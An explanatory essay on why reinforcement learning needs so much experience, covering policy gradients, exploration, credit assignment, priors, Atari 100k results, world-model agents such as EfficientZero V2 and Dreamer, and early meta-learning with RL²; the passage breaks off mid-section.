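# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, and whether reinforcement learning can discover better learning algorithms

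## What sample efficiency is, and why trial-and-error learning needs so much data

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely, without being shown the right answer. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play board and video games, steer robots and, more recently, solve mathematics and programming problems.

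Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually sample-inefficient. A person can pick up a simple video game in minutes, while an RL system that starts from nothing may need the equivalent of weeks of play. This raises the questions of whether RL can produce broadly capable behaviour from an amount of experience that anyone could supply, and whether its inefficiency matters in the long run. An inefficient RL algorithm might use a huge amount of experience to discover a better learning algorithm, which could then save enough experience to make up for it.

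### A small game

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the basic terms with a game played on five squares in a column. The agent, or learner, stands on one of the three inner squares and can move up or down. The environment consists of the squares and the rules that turn a move into a new position. The game ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom square. Reaching the bottom square brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. The agent's policy is its rule for picking the next move. A new agent might toss a coin on every square, but the best policy is always to move down. One complete attempt, from the start to either end of the column, is called a rollout (many authors write "episode").

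The return is the total reward of a rollout. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the agent prefers to reach them sooner. With a discount of 0.9 per move, an agent that starts in the centre earns 0.9 by the direct two-move route and about 0.73 by a four-move detour. With a discount of 0, only the next reward would count, so the agent would have a reason to prefer one move to the other only in the square beside the goal. Whatever the discount, the aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

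A table of moves would be enough for five squares. For anything larger the policy is usually a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers, its parameters, go by the symbol θ. The network takes in the current state s and puts out a probability π(a | s) for each possible action a. Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change to θ would raise the expected return J fastest, and then make that change. In its simplest form the estimate rests on this formula:

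∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (R − b) ]

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to shift the parameters to make the action taken at step t more probable. R is the return of the whole rollout, and the baseline b is a reference level, commonly the return the agent could have expected beforehand. The sum runs over every action in the rollout, and E is the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce. If a rollout went better than expected, the update makes each action in it somewhat more likely, and if it went worse, the update makes each one less likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, similarly describes the effect for REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that was one of the earliest of this kind.

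In the column game, a coin-tossing agent that starts in the centre wins half the time, so b is 0.5. Suppose it moves up, down, down, down and reaches the goal. R − b is 0.5, and all four moves get the same positive weight, although the first was a detour. The agent left the centre square once upwards and once downwards, so the updates for those two moves cancel. In the next rollout, it moves up twice and loses. R − b is −0.5, and both upward moves become less likely. Without the baseline, this rollout would have had a weight of zero, and the agent would have learned nothing from it.

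*Part 3*, OpenAI's tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, derives the gradient in a few lines. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The agent can therefore improve without knowing any of the rules, which is the method's appeal. But it cannot calculate the average E and has to estimate it by playing, which is why the method needs so much data.

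That estimate is noisy. Stanford's course notes, *Policy Gradients*, explain that a single return is a noisy measure of every action in the rollout, including many that did not affect it. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the error slowly, with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many rollouts. Much of the technical work on policy gradients therefore goes into reducing the noise in other ways, such as the baseline. The baseline does not bias the estimate. The probabilities of all actions sum to one whatever θ is, so the pushes on them average to zero, and multiplying those pushes by the same b leaves the average at zero. Another method is to weight each action only by the rewards that came after it. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, and OpenAI notes that dropping them reduces the number of rollouts needed.

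The basic method also needs new rollouts after every update, because the formula holds only for rollouts from the current policy. It discards the old ones. Other RL methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, but they have complications of their own.

### Four costs that often go by one name

An algorithm's efficiency can be measured in environment steps, rollouts or computing power. An environment step is one action and the environment's response. A rollout is a complete attempt, which may take two steps in the column game and thousands in a video game, so two agents that have each completed a hundred rollouts may have taken very different numbers of steps. Murphy uses "sample inefficient" for methods that may need many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy, and adds that this is a problem when real-world interactions are expensive. On a physical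 robot, every step takes time and wears out parts. In a fast simulator, steps are quick, and the main constraint is the computing power needed to run the simulator and, above all, to update the network.

The fourth quantity is information, which the agent uses the other three to obtain. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A reward that only records success or failure carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only if the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average reward carries about 0.011 bits, because failure was nearly certain beforehand. The same calculation applies to language models trained only on whether their answers are right or wrong.

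*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) proposes a measure of this kind for whole games. It is the entropy of the returns from random play, or the average information in one return. A low value means that nearly all attempts earn the same return, so a beginner has little to learn from. The value is very low for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for this problem, and for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which random play earns −200 every time. The paper acknowledges that the measure can make a game look too easy when small early rewards vary the returns but the main reward is much harder to reach. The measure also ignores what the agent can learn from its observations, which may be much more than it learns from the reward.

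A method can need less experience but more computation, as the natural gradient does. It refines the update described above, which treats a shift of a given size as equally large whichever parameter it affects, even though some parameters hardly change the agent's behaviour and others change it drastically. The natural gradient measures a shift by how far it moves the policy's action probabilities, and corrects the step accordingly. According to Murphy, it typically converges faster and more robustly than the plain method but takes more computation. Since each update uses fresh rollouts, fewer updates mean less experience. However, the exact correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a modest network of a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries, so researchers use approximations. The extra computation is probably worthwhile for someone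 training a robot, but might not be for someone with a very fast simulator.

### Exploration: the reward has to turn up first

An agent that has never received a reward learns nothing from the policy gradient. For example, suppose an agent must choose left or right 20 times in a row, and the correct side varies from step to step. A wrong choice ends the rollout with a return of 0, and only the full correct sequence gives a return of 1.

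A random player gets through the chain with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million attempts on average to get the first reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* derives the general rule that the expected number of attempts doubles with every choice added to the chain. At one attempt per second, 20 choices take 12 days on average and 30 choices take 34 years. Some players take much longer than average, and about 37% would still have found no reward after 1,048,576 attempts at the 20-choice chain.

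The agent also doesn't improve while it waits for its first success. Every return is 0 and the expected return is 0, so R − b is 0 too, and attempt number 900,000 comes from exactly the same policy as the first. Each attempt yields about 0.00002 bits of information, which adds up to roughly 21 bits over a million attempts. Singling out one sequence among a million takes 20 bits, so the reward does eventually provide enough information, but very slowly.

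An agent that explored better could succeed in a handful of attempts. When a rollout ends at the seventh choice, the agent has learned that the other option was correct there. If it remembers this and always continues to the first choice it has not yet settled, it will fail at most 20 times, and 10 times on average. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives a similar example, in which a diver moves through an N by N grid. The diver sinks one row per move, going left or right, and can reach a chest in the far corner only by moving right every time. Random play needs 2ᴺ rollouts on average to reach the chest, while an agent that remembers which actions moved it right needs at most N.

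Each of the diver's moves to the right carries a small penalty, and the chest is as likely to hold a bomb as treasure. An agent that only maximises the reward it currently expects will never go to the chest, because it expects a certain penalty and an average gain of zero. Adding random moves, which the paper calls the most widely used form of exploration, hardly helps, because the agent would have to go against its own estimates N times in a row. It needs to take steps that bring neither reward nor immediate information but lead to somewhere it can learn something. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of diagnostic tests for agents, uses the grid to test this ability.

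The comparison between a million attempts and ten is a little unfair to random play, though, because the fast explorer works only because it was given the type of puzzle in advance. *Deep Exploration* notes that the fast strategy is specialised to this example and does not carry over to other problems.

### Credit assignment: which action earned it?

Even when rewards are plentiful, the agent still has to work out what it did right. This is called the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

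In a modified version of the chain, all 20 choices always take place, but only the first affects the reward. Going left at the start leads to a reward of 1 at the end, and going right leads to 0. An agent that chooses at random now wins half the time, so exploration is easy and each return carries a full bit of information. But the agent can't tell from a single win which of the 20 actions caused it, and the policy gradient reinforces all of them equally.

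Only repeated rollouts can distinguish the first choice, which affects the result, from the other 19, which don't. Every rollout pushes the first choice towards left, since a win makes left more likely and a loss makes right less likely. The pushes on the other choices go either way equally often. If each push counts as one unit, then over a batch of 100 rollouts the first choice moves 100 units in the correct direction, while each of the others typically ends up about 10 units from zero in an arbitrary direction. The useful push stands out over the whole batch, but in any single rollout 19 of the 20 pushes are noise. Longer sequences add more irrelevant actions, and if luck also affects the result, even the push on the useful action will sometimes go the wrong way.

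*Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) describes a standard test based on this principle. The agent decides whether to take an umbrella, then makes a chain of unrelated decisions, and learns only in the final state whether its choice about the umbrella was right. One version lengthens the chain, and another adds irrelevant details to what the agent observes.

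An agent can play optimally without correctly assigning credit to its actions. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example much like the altered chain, in which only the first action affects the result. An agent that gets that action right and then acts at random is playing optimally, but its behaviour doesn't show that the later actions made no difference. To recognise this, the agent would need some measure of how much each action influenced the outcome. The usual measure is the expected return after taking an action, which is fairly easy to learn but captures only a statistical association. A measure of causal influence would hold up much better when the task changes, but Pignatelli and colleagues note that it is very hard to learn from experience alone. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes credit-assignment techniques as not strictly necessary, though they often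 make optimisation much simpler. This fits the arithmetic above, since the noise averages out with enough rollouts.

### The prior: a blank network must also learn to see

A person playing an unfamiliar video game already knows that the coloured patches are objects, that objects persist when they pass behind something, that ladders are for climbing and that a falling character is in danger. This knowledge is part of the person's prior, which is what a learner knows or assumes before starting a task. A neural network with random parameters has almost none of this knowledge. It receives an Atari screen as 33,600 pixels, with no indication that neighbouring pixels are related apart from whatever its designers built into its architecture. It has to learn to interpret the screen using only the score as feedback.

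All three reasons for needing so much data apply here. The agent has no signal from which to learn vision until it finds rewards, and it cannot recognise that it has been in a similar position before until it can tell a key from a wall. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024), which considers networks as models of the brain, describes weak built-in assumptions as a well-known limitation of deep learning, because they mean it needs implausible volumes of data over timescales too long for any animal. Engineers have long had a remedy in image recognition, which the researcher Risto Vuorio explained on the podcast TalkRL. They first train a network on a huge general collection of pictures, then adapt it to a narrower subject, such as the vegetables in a supermarket, for which far fewer pictures exist. RL had no equivalent in 2016, and agents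 generally started from zero.

Even a slight prior can make a large difference. If the correct side in the 20-choice chain is always the right, the puzzle is no longer exponentially hard for a neural network, because networks tend to generalise. A network that has begun to choose right more often on the early squares will easily come to do so on the later ones too. This tendency was not designed for the puzzle, and it is useless in the version where the correct side varies.

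Designers can also supply knowledge through the reward, by giving extra points for progress towards the goal, but this can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A safe form of the bonus gives every state a score Φ for how promising it looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent loses whatever it gained from moving to a promising state when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going back and forth, and the best policy stays the same. The designer still has to know which states look promising.

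This complicates any comparison between people and machines. If an adult and an untrained network each play a game for ten minutes, they get the same amount of experience with that game, but the adult has far more experience overall. Whether to count the adult's childhood, or the evolution of the eye, depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

### Three things "RL discovers a better RL algorithm" can mean

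If a better prior reduces the data needed for learning, RL might be able to acquire one by itself. This is the idea behind meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains a learner across many tasks so that its inner loop learns each task faster. Jacob Beck, who wrote a survey of the field with Vuorio and others, described it on TalkRL as using a slow RL algorithm to learn a fast one for a particular domain of problems.

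Using an outer loop to learn a better algorithm saves data overall only if the algorithm is used on enough tasks. Suppose the outer loop takes a billion environment steps and reduces the steps needed for each new task from ten million to one million. The total saving first exceeds the billion steps at the 112th task. If there are only 20 tasks to solve, the slow algorithm would need less data overall. If the new tasks are unlike those in training, the saving may never appear. However, people who talk about RL discovering a better algorithm can mean quite different things by it.

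The outer loop may produce a network that learns within its own memory. This loop is ordinary RL, run on a network that keeps a running record of its observations, actions and rewards. After training, the network's parameters can stay fixed. On a new task, the result of each action changes the network's internal activity, which changes how it acts next. Sandbrink and Summerfield call this learning "in context", as distinct from learning "in weights", the slow adjustment of parameters. Nobody can write the new algorithm down, because it exists only as the behaviour of that network. It can start to improve within the first few steps of a task, but there is little reason to expect it to work on tasks very different from those it trained on.

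A second possibility is to learn the update rule, the formula an agent uses to change its parameters. The outer loop might, for instance, replace the policy-gradient expression above with a small network that computes some other target. The agent still starts out untrained and still learns through perhaps thousands of updates, but it should learn more from each one. Because the rule is separate from any particular agent, researchers can test whether it still works with a new network and a new game. Vuorio pointed out that such a rule can also be learned during a single long task and used later in the same task, without a collection of tasks.

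A language model trained partly by RL can also search for new learning algorithms by writing them as code. People can read the code, test it and run it anywhere. The search can draw on what the model has learned from published research, which makes it harder to tell how much of a discovery is due to RL. Scoring each proposed algorithm requires training a new agent with it from start to finish, so a single rollout for the language model may include millions of environment steps for that agent.

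## 2013 to 2025: learning games from scratch with less and less experience

In 2013 researchers at the AI company DeepMind taught a neural network to play Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score. Their algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), became the reference point for later work on sample efficiency, and the games became the standard test.

DQN does not adjust action probabilities directly, as policy-gradient methods do. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays perfectly afterwards. Once the values are right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest one. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the equation that correct values satisfy:

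Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the five-square column game, with a discount of 0.9, moving down from the square beside the goal earns 1 and ends the game, so that move is worth 1. From the centre, moving down is worth 0.9, while moving up is worth only 0.729 because the agent then has to come back.

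A new network's values are wrong. To improve them, DQN computes the right-hand side of the equation for each stored move, using its current estimates, and shifts Q(s, a) a little towards the result. Each update needs only a single move, which can be an old one, so the agent can keep its past moves in a "replay buffer" and train on them repeatedly. The original DQN made one update for every four environment steps, a "replay ratio" of 0.25. It occasionally took a random action to explore.

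Researchers commonly train such an agent for 200 million frames on each game, which *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes as a widely recognised benchmark. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so this is about 926 hours of play, or nearly 39 days without a break. The agent takes one action for every four frames, which makes 50 million environment steps. It then starts the next game with an untrained network.

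Atari scores differ wildly in scale, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, random play earns 1.7 points and the reference human earns 30.5, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent that earns 16.1 points, halfway between the two, has a normalised score of 0.5. The human figures come from professional game testers whom DeepMind employed for its DQN study, so a normalised score of 1 means good play but far from the best possible.

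### Irpan's critique

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) used Atari to show how inefficient the field's best algorithms were. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined several improvements to DQN, had the best result at the time. It needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach human level on the median game of 57, while most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached that level even after 200 million.

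The problem extended beyond Atari and learning from pixels. Simulated robots in a popular set of tasks needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn to move, even though the simulator gave them the position and speed of every joint. Irpan blamed the generality of RL, since an algorithm that assumes almost nothing about its environment has to learn from experience what a designer could have built in. For example, a standard planning method easily beat DQN at Atari when it could try out moves in the game's own software. Irpan admitted the comparison was unfair because DQN did no planning, but it showed how much an accurate model of the game helped.

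Irpan also considered how much sample efficiency matters when experience is easy to generate. It hardly matters in games, but most real-world tasks have no fast and accurate simulator.

### What people know before they start

Another reply is that people have years of experience before they first play the game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this experience helps. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it in several versions, each hiding some of the cues people normally rely on, but kept the rules, layout and shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online, told them nothing about the goal, and let nobody play twice.

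| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same textures, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
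| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the object cues hidden together | 20 or more | 40 |

Specific knowledge, such as what a key is for, mattered less than general assumptions. People did worst when they could no longer tell which things were objects, or assume that similar-looking things behave alike. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, so Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players also said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average would probably have been higher if nobody had dropped out.

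Most of these changes should not affect an RL agent, since it has no such knowledge to lose. Dubey and colleagues tested this on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the RL agents of the time. Their agent got a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. It needed about 4 million actions on both the normal game and a version with uninformative pictures, whereas people needed about 3,000 on the normal game and 6,500 on the other. Hiding the objects' identities made no significant difference to the agent either. Only removing visual similarity slowed it down, roughly doubling the number of actions. This is probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of the picture, and so treats similar patches alike from the start.

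These numbers also show roughly how much of the gap the hidden cues explain. People on the small game made about 3,000 inputs per minute. At that rate, 20 minutes on the large game is about 60,000 inputs, still about 65 times fewer than the agent needed on the easier game. The remaining gap may not be due to a better learning algorithm in the brain, because the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

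Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, with a robot and a princess, 30 people walked straight to the princess. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent that starts with a theory

If prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage, a machine with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents such a machine, called EMPA. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and searches for a short program that describes the game's rules: how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how a player wins or loses. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible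 programs.

EMPA weighs these programs by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

The probability of a program θ, given the states s and actions a so far, is proportional to its initial probability times the probability it assigned to those states. All programs start out equally probable, so the prior knowledge is in the programming language, which can only describe a world of objects, contacts and goals. The most informative experiment in that world is to make two types of object touch for the first time, so EMPA plans routes that do this. It then simulates future moves in the most probable program and breaks the task of winning into smaller goals.

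Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn as plain coloured blocks for both people and machines. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels completed, multiplied by levels completed per step. A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times more than one who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps. By this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players have to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two and had not completed the others after a million.

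When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration strategy with random moves, EMPA failed many of the games completely, because it was too unlikely to find a way to win by chance.

But EMPA had large advantages. It didn't have to learn to see, and its programs used part of the language the games were written in, so its hypotheses almost always included something close to the right answer. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely. They also point out that algorithms like Double DQN were never meant to learn this fast. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when a deep RL agent is still exploring at random. The experiment shows that the right prior can reduce the experience needed by a factor of a thousand, but people wrote this prior by hand. It remained an open question whether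 a machine could learn such a prior from experience.

### Atari in two hours

Meanwhile, other researchers were reducing the amount of data needed by neural networks that did start from scratch. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a much stricter test, now known as Atari 100k. It allows 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour 51 minutes of play. The usual allowance is 200 million frames, 500 times as many. None of the 26 games needs advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note, so success doesn't show that an agent can cope with the hardest Atari games.

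Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, collected the human-normalised scores of the main agents:

| Agent | Year | Main method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice in a learned model of the game | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | Extra training in predicting its own future representations | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search in a learned model | 1.95 | 1.09 |
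| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice in a learned model | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | A larger network and more updates per step | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Improved search and reuse of old data | 2.43 | 1.29 |

Most of these agents learn a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows from each action. There were reasons to expect this to help. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) had argued that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning, and that this was hard to explain unless the player had a model to plan with. Learning a world model also makes better use of the available information. The reward may provide only a fraction of a bit per attempt, but the agent can check its prediction against every new screen.

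### EfficientZero V2: search before acting, then search again

EfficientZero V2 predicts a compressed version of the next screen rather than its individual pixels. One network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. Training adjusts this second network so that, over sequences of five steps, its predicted rewards match those the agent received and its predicted states resemble the compressed versions of the screens that followed. Two further networks suggest actions and estimate the future return from a state.

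To choose a move in an Atari game, the agent samples eight candidate actions, favouring those its policy network prefers but with some added randomness. It then runs 16 simulations. Each one follows a sequence of actions through the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the value network to estimate what would come after the last imagined step:

r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r̂ₕ₋₁ + γᴴ V(ŝₕ)

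In this formula, r̂ and ŝ are predicted rewards and states, H is the number of imagined steps, and V is the value network's estimate. The search compares the candidates in rounds and discards the weaker half each time, so that the remaining simulations go to the more promising ones. The agent then plays the last candidate left.

Wang and colleagues also train the policy network to imitate the search. If the world model and the value estimates are accurate, the action the search selects is on average at least as good as one the policy network would have picked by itself. The improved policy then gives the next search better candidates to start from. Unlike the policy gradient, the search selects an action for each position to train on, without waiting for the return.

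The third part of the method is reanalyzing old experience. Suppose that early in training the agent reached a good position in Breakout and then missed the ball. The stored rewards make the position look bad because they reflect how badly the agent played at the time. EfficientZero V2 searches such positions again with its latest networks to update the recommended move, and averages the simulations to update the value. It still uses real rewards for the value early in training, when the world model is poor, and for its most recent moves throughout. Wang and colleagues tested this mixture of searched and reward-based values separately in three difficult Atari games. In Asterix the score was 61,810, compared with 26,023 when the agent used only the stored rewards, and in Qbert it was 16,058, compared with 9,463. In Up N Down the gain was small, and another method of estimating values scored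 slightly higher.

EfficientZero V2's median normalised score of 1.29 is a better guide to its typical performance than its mean of 2.43, because Breakout and Demon Attack, with scores of about 14 and 12, account for two-fifths of the total across the 26 games. The agent beat the human reference in 15 of them.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, notes that the original EfficientZero also reset levels early to get more varied data, which complicates comparisons. Still, agents that practise in a world model without searching ahead have scored much lower. Among those listed in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the highest mean is 1.46 and the highest median is 0.58. That paper also names EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art.

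At the end of 2026, EfficientZero V2 still appears to hold the record by mean and median. The newest results come from agents without a world model. In November 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues presented MeanQ-BBF, which trains five copies of BBF and averages their value estimates to reduce noise. They report an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, so that games like Breakout don't dominate. MeanQ-BBF scored 0.96 and a single BBF scored 0.84, but these scores can't be compared with the means and medians above. Both agents also made fewer updates per step than BBF needs for its best results, to save computing power. *NASDAQ* (2026) presents another agent without search, which matched EfficientZero V2's score of 75 in Boxing but scored only 1,320 in Asterix.

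### Dreamer: practice in imagination

The Dreamer agents instead practise whole sequences of moves inside a world model, then act on what they have learned without searching before each move.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each screen into a short code and keeps a running memory of what has happened. From the memory and the latest action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It is also trained to reconstruct the screen from the code, so the code must keep the important details.

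To train its "actor" network, DreamerV3 takes a situation from its stored experience and simulates about 16 steps from there. The actor chooses the actions, and the world model predicts their consequences. A "critic" network estimates the return from each simulated state, including rewards beyond the last step. The actor then learns by the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. Each update uses fresh rollouts from the world model, so it requires no more steps in the game.

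Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the model's internal representations, and found that the agent depended mostly on reconstructing its observations and much less on the reward. This suggests that most of what a Dreamer agent learns about a game is how the game works, knowledge it could also use for other goals.

DreamerV3's scores on Atari 100k are moderate, but it worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of lessons. To find a diamond, a player must obtain a series of 12 items in a large, randomly generated world. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps per second. Experienced players take about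 20 minutes. The researchers had made it easier for the agent to break blocks, which normally requires holding a key down.

The next version, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without playing the game itself (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The agent first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict which situations bring rewards. Finally, it practised by RL inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it had imitated.

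They tested the agent in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Practice in imagination raised success rates above those of imitation alone, and helped most with the hardest items. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which imitated 270,000 hours of online video, rarely made anything more advanced than sticks.

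Dreamer 4 reduces the experience an agent has to gather itself, which matters for a robot that could break something while learning. It doesn't reduce the total, though. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of human play, nearly twice the 1,389 hours that DreamerV3 spent in the game, although the two agents had different controls to master. A more promising result is that the recordings hardly needed labels. Given the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when it had them for every hour. World models might therefore be able to learn mostly from ordinary video.

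### Do imagined games count as experience?

These agents save real steps by doing more computation for each one. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 needed less interaction when they used a larger network or more updates per step. MeanQ-BBF takes about eight times as much computing time as BBF for a modest improvement. But more computation alone isn't enough. When Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged a single BBF network to a similar size, it took 14 times as long to train and its score fell to 0.72.

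Under EfficientZero V2's settings, each update uses 256 stored positions and searches each one again with 16 simulated steps, for a total of about 4,100. At one update per real step, that is roughly 400 million simulated steps for 100,000 real ones. DQN took 50 million real steps in its 926 hours.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to leaving imagined steps out of comparisons between machines and people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained on some 40 million games against itself. If it turned out that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find this interesting, but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People can't practise in their heads without limit. Someone mentally replaying a chess game isn't paying much attention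 to anything else, so imagination replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes accepts that the method is useful when data are scarce and computing power is plentiful, but he objects to using it as evidence that machines now learn as efficiently as people.

One possible reply is that the brain may run many fast simulations unconsciously. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, and studying the agents can't settle the question. Unlike real steps, imagined steps add no new information about the game, since everything in EfficientZero V2's simulations comes from two hours of play and the assumptions built into its networks. The 100,000 steps are therefore a correct measure of how much an agent has to observe. But Byrnes's objection seems right when comparing how much practice people and machines need, and the two-hour figure is misleading for that purpose.

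### Sparse rewards and long tasks

A world model can't make up for experience the agent has never had. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Random play and EfficientZero V2 both scored 0, compared with a human reference score of 29.6. If no crossing has ever succeeded, the model has no examples of reward to learn from, so it can't guide the search toward one. Some simpler agents did much better, including BBF with 25.5, so deep RL can make progress on the game at this budget. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, no agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison came close to the human score of 69,571. EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8, and the best agent, DreamerV3, scored 882.

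Long tasks are difficult because each predicted step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up. Wang and colleagues suspect that even DreamerV3's 15 or so imagined steps may be too many, but finding a diamond takes a human player about 24,000 actions. The critic therefore has to estimate how much reward lies beyond the imagined steps. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally, and suggests that its memory may be too short for the task.

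Dreamer 4 has a more accurate model, but it too can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its predicted inventory sometimes change for no reason. In the diamond test, it followed a fixed list of intermediate goals that Hafner and colleagues had written, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

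## 2016 to 2023: the first agents that learned how to learn

EMPA learned quickly because people had written its prior by hand. Five years earlier, in November 2016, two teams, one at Berkeley and OpenAI and the other at DeepMind, had published a way for a neural network to acquire a prior from experience, using ordinary RL. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) began *RL²* with the gap between DQN's weeks of play on each Atari game and the two hours the human tester had needed, which they attributed largely to the lack of a good prior. Their agent acquires a prior by practising on many related tasks, until it can learn a new task within a few attempts.

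### A learner inside a network's memory

RL² uses a recurrent network whose hidden state, a list of numbers passed from each step to the next, serves as the agent's memory. At every step the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether a rollout has just ended. It combines these with the hidden state to produce a new hidden state and a probability for each action.

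The training program draws a task at random, lets the agent attempt it several times, and then draws another. It keeps the hidden state from one rollout to the next, and wipes it only when the task changes. The outer loop adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the total reward over all the rollouts on a task. Leaving out the discount factor, the objective is:

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], where each action aₜ comes from π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ)

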